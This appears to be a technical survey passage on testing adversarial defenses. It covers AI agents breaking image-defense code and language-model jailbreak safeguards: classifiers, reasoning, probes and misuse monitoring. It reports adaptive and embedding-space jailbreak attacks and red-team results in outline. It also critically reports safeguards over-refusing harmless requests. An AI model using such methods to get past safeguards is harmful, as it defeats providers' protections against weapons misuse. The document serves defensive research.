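AI agents can now do some of the work of attacking defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark to measure how much. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint site over ten years and found 211 diverse defenses with public code. They got the code running for only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code.

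The agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. The agent works through four steps. For each step, the table shows the number of research implementations, out of 51, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. It was the best model in the first version of the study.

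| Step | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Compute a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make a successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Make a successful multi-step attack | 11 |

The agent failed on most of the defenses before attempting an attack. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

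Agents reduced MagNet's accuracy from 71% to 0.1%, and the 2023 detector BAARD's from 94% to zero. But they lowered the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' detector only from 49% to 36%, and didn't lower the honeypot defense's accuracy at all. People had already broken these last two defenses. Memorized attacks probably didn't inflate the agents' scores much, because giving a model the published attack on a defense hardly improved its success rate.

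Scores rose quickly between the first and final versions of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). In the first version, the best model broke 21% of the research implementations. The final version reports that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the course defenses, while the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%.

The 2020 claim is therefore too strong if it means that designing an attack always requires a person. But breaking a defense in this benchmark doesn't always take a clever adaptive attack, since some fall to ordinary PGD once their code runs and has a gradient. The agents in the first version never found a fix when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, and finding one is much of what Tramèr and colleagues meant by designing an attack. Those results date from 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable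 since, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what current agents can do. The narrower claim that no single fixed attack suits every defense still holds.

### A protocol for testing a detector

The following procedure combines the recommendations in these studies with checks that would have caught the errors above.

1. **State the claim.** Give the dataset, the distance, ε, the false-positive rate and what the attacker knows. Compare the claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε to that of the best classifier at ε/2, as in Tramèr's audit.
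2. **Measure errors on clean images.** Use more than MNIST, and include images from the setting where the detector will run. Report the ROC curve and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, or lower if attacks will be rare.
3. **Run strong attacks that ignore the detector.** Use C&W and PGD with many steps, including high-confidence examples. If the detector misses these, there is no need to go further.
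4. **Attack the classifier and detector together with full access.** Start with the simplest loss that covers the whole system, and add terms only if the attack fails without them. Try several weights, selective and orthogonal descent, and matching the features of a clean image. Average over any randomness, and try every wrong label if the claim covers untargeted attacks. Count an image as broken if any of these attacks succeeds.
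5. **Test the attack itself.** It should pass both the regular and the inverted planted-example checks, and reach complete success when there is no bound. Success should not fall when ε grows, and doubling the number of steps should make little difference.
6. **Recheck the finished images.** Save them, reload them and run them through the original system. Measure each one's distance from the original image, not from an intermediate version, and compare its label with the correct one.
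7. **Try a transfer attack from a substitute.** Carlini and Wagner consider this informative mainly when a detector stops oblivious attacks but not white-box ones. It is also a useful check on step 4, because if a transfer attack works where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack was too weak.
8. **Let others attack it.** Release the code, the trained models and the adversarial images. The designers of seven of the ten defenses in the 2017 study never released their code, even when asked, while code for all thirteen in the 2020 study was available. An AI agent is a cheap additional attacker, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in Carlini and colleagues' first tests, but its failure is not evidence that the detector is robust.

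## What carries over to language models that judge inputs before answering

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes text in reply to a prompt. Its provider forbids some uses, including help with making weapons, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a forbidden answer anyway. To stop jailbreaks, providers check prompts before or while the model answers, much as a detector checks images for a classifier. The lessons about testing image detectors also apply to these checks, but some of the theory does not.

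### Three kinds of check

The simplest check looks for unnatural text. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

( 1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) )^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.001, it is 1,000. The filter rejects prompts above a threshold, which can catch the random-looking strings that some automated attacks produce.

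Perplexity filtering is the text version of testing an image's statistics, and it has the same weakness. Perplexity measures how typical a prompt's text is, not whether the request is harmful, so a filter can accept a harmful request in plain English and reject harmless but unusual code. A related defense paraphrases the prompt before the model processes it, much as feature squeezing simplifies an image. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing can make answers worse and that attackers can plan for it.

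The second kind of check is a separate classifier for harmful requests, which resembles the auxiliary networks that detect adversarial images. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a version from the AI company Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate examples of both. They added translations, paraphrases and automatically generated jailbreaks, then trained two language models on these examples. One judges the prompt, and the other judges the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

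In the third kind of check, the model itself reasons about the request before answering, without a separate score or threshold. The closest image detector is Grosse and colleagues' network, which uses an extra class to reject images as well as label them. Reasoning also resembles the stability tests, because it uses more computation on each input. But stability tests compare predictions on altered copies, and Zaremba and colleagues point out that such methods depend on knowing what changes an attacker might make. A model can still reason about a request unlike any it has seen.

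### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave the company's o1 models more computation for reasoning, without training them against the attacks. They first tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 forbidden requests. The models became more robust almost steadily as computation increased.

Zaremba and colleagues then used another language model as an attacker, which learned from its failures and could try up to 25 times per request. It succeeded within a few attempts, however much computation the defending model used. They attribute this more to the grading than to the models, because much of the information has legitimate uses and an answer could count as harmful without breaking OpenAI's policies. Even so, nothing in the results on known jailbreaks suggested this outcome.

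More reasoning helped against the adaptive attacker when the rules were clear. For example, it lowered the attacker's success rate at making the model give a particular wrong answer to a math problem.

More computation also made attacks harder for people. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level of computation, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Even the highest level only about doubled the number of attempts, and the differences are uncertain because each average comes from only 20 successful prompts.

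In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks bypassed twelve defenses for language models, most at success rates above 90%.

The first constitutional classifiers did better against human attackers. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

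Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the human testers never attacked this version directly, so the strong result against them applies only to the earlier version.

### The check and the model as one system

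A language model and its checks have to be judged together, as do an image detector and its classifier. One report to Sharma and colleagues appeared to show a completely successful attack, but they found that the system had failed because of an error in the surrounding software, although the classifier had worked.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with an "exchange classifier" that reads both, because an answer can look harmless out of context. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier.

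In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own inner activations. Metzen and colleagues' image detector likewise read the classifier's features. In one example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the two logits:

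z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 past attack exchanges, so it is less clear how much their mistakes would differ under an attack optimized against both.

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

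| System | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computation. Its refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported for the first classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

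Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 queries. That was the lowest rate of any system tested, but one vulnerability is too few to support the claim that the system is the most robust. At the previous system's rate, testers would have found 1.7 on average in that many queries, and one or none almost half the time. The evidence that the newer designs are more robust than the oldest is stronger, because together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. However, the guarded models and some of the questions also changed between tests.

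Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage system without the probe had also passed that test, but experts outside the reward program later used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it, meaning ones that work on most forbidden questions in a field. As with image detectors, a failed attack may only mean that the attackers did not search well enough.

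A reasoning model's robustness depends partly on what the attacker can see. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that extra reasoning also made smaller, openly available models more robust. But when attackers could read the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example from adversarial training. The tests included white-box attacks on images. Less robust models also benefited when the attacks were weaker, so reasoning seems to supplement robust training more than replace it.

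### False alarms set the threshold

Papers on image detectors often allow a false-positive rate of 5%. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so its false-positive rate was at most a hundredth of the 5% allowed in those papers. Language-model providers need such low rates because nearly all prompts are harmless, and even a low error rate affects many users. Sharma and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives.

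The range of forbidden topics also affects the false-positive rate. The 0.38-point increase was for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. A classifier built with the same method, but with a different constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). With this "safety margin", an attack can get past the classifier and still reach only low-risk material. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence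 of how well the classifier blocks new ones. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

The margin was even wider in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost all queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that blocked requests go to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests. If so, the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which is more useful than just raising its threshold.

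Passing a flagged request to an older model is better for the user than refusing it, but the user may still get a worse answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the agent tasks it answered itself, while the older model passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it, though the two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty. By September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still triggered more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

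### What is different about text

PGD is much harder to use on text than on images. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 0.01 but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the attacker can compute a gradient, but a step along that gradient usually doesn't land on a real token.

Zaremba and colleagues removed this obstacle in one experiment by letting the attacker change the lists of numbers directly, which ordinary users can't do. With no limit on the changes, the attack's success rate quickly approached 100%. With a limit, more reasoning helped the model resist, though the attack was still quite effective when it altered enough tokens. Some of the apparent robustness of language models may therefore come from the difficulty of searching through text. Models that also accept images don't have this protection for their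 image input. More reasoning improved o1's accuracy on adversarial images with an ε of 16/255, but the attackers had made those images to fool a different model.

Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. The number of changed words is a valid distance, but it doesn't track whether the correct response has changed. Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification needs a distance that tracks this, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

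An adversarial image is an altered version of a clean one, and its correct label is usually clear, but a harmful prompt may have no clean original. Judging a prompt requires deciding what it means and what someone could do with the answer. People often disagree about this, and a better classifier can't remove errors that come from that disagreement. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human graders struggled to agree on whether some answers were harmful. Biology has many such cases. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

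The attacker's goal is often different too. Someone attacking an image classifier needs only one wrong label, but someone trying to make a weapon may need reliable answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues' most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten 0.6% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attackers can retry and use other sources.

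### Limits on filters that are faster than the model

A different theoretical result does apply to text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot recognize harmful prompts.

- A simple generator produces many different harmless prompts, which the filter must nearly always accept.
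- A second generator, about as fast as the first, produces prompts that lead the model to give harmful answers.
- The filter can query the model during its training but can't see the model's parameters or inner activations.

The theorem is that for any such harmless generator, there are a harmful generator and a model for which no sufficiently fast filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the hidden request, but the filter doesn't.

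Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem rules out a method that produces a fast, reliable filter for every possible model. It doesn't show that filters must fail on the models people use, and the experiments with constitutional classifiers suggest that filters can at least make attacks much harder.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. Their theorem doesn't rule out checks that use the model's own computation, such as Cunningham and colleagues' probe or a model that reasons about the request, but it doesn't show that these work. Checking the answer may also help. Ball and colleagues proved that answer checks can fail too, even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only when it is hard to tell whether the answer itself is harmful.

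### What the provider can do after a failed check

A provider can limit how many prompts an account sends and close accounts that repeatedly trigger a check, so it matters more how many attempts an attack needs. Raising that number from 11 to 22.6 would make little difference if attackers could keep trying without limit or penalty, but more if each attempt risked the account. As with image detectors that look for similar queries, attackers may respond by opening new accounts or developing their attacks on other models first.

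Checks can also run after the model has answered, which is too late to stop the answer but can still identify the user. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation right after responding. The assessment includes the type of harm and a priority for human review. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

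On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude misuse that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. Its false-positive rate is at least 20 times that of Cunningham and colleagues' final system, but a higher rate is easier to accept when a flag doesn't block the answer.

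Providers can also apply different checks to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.
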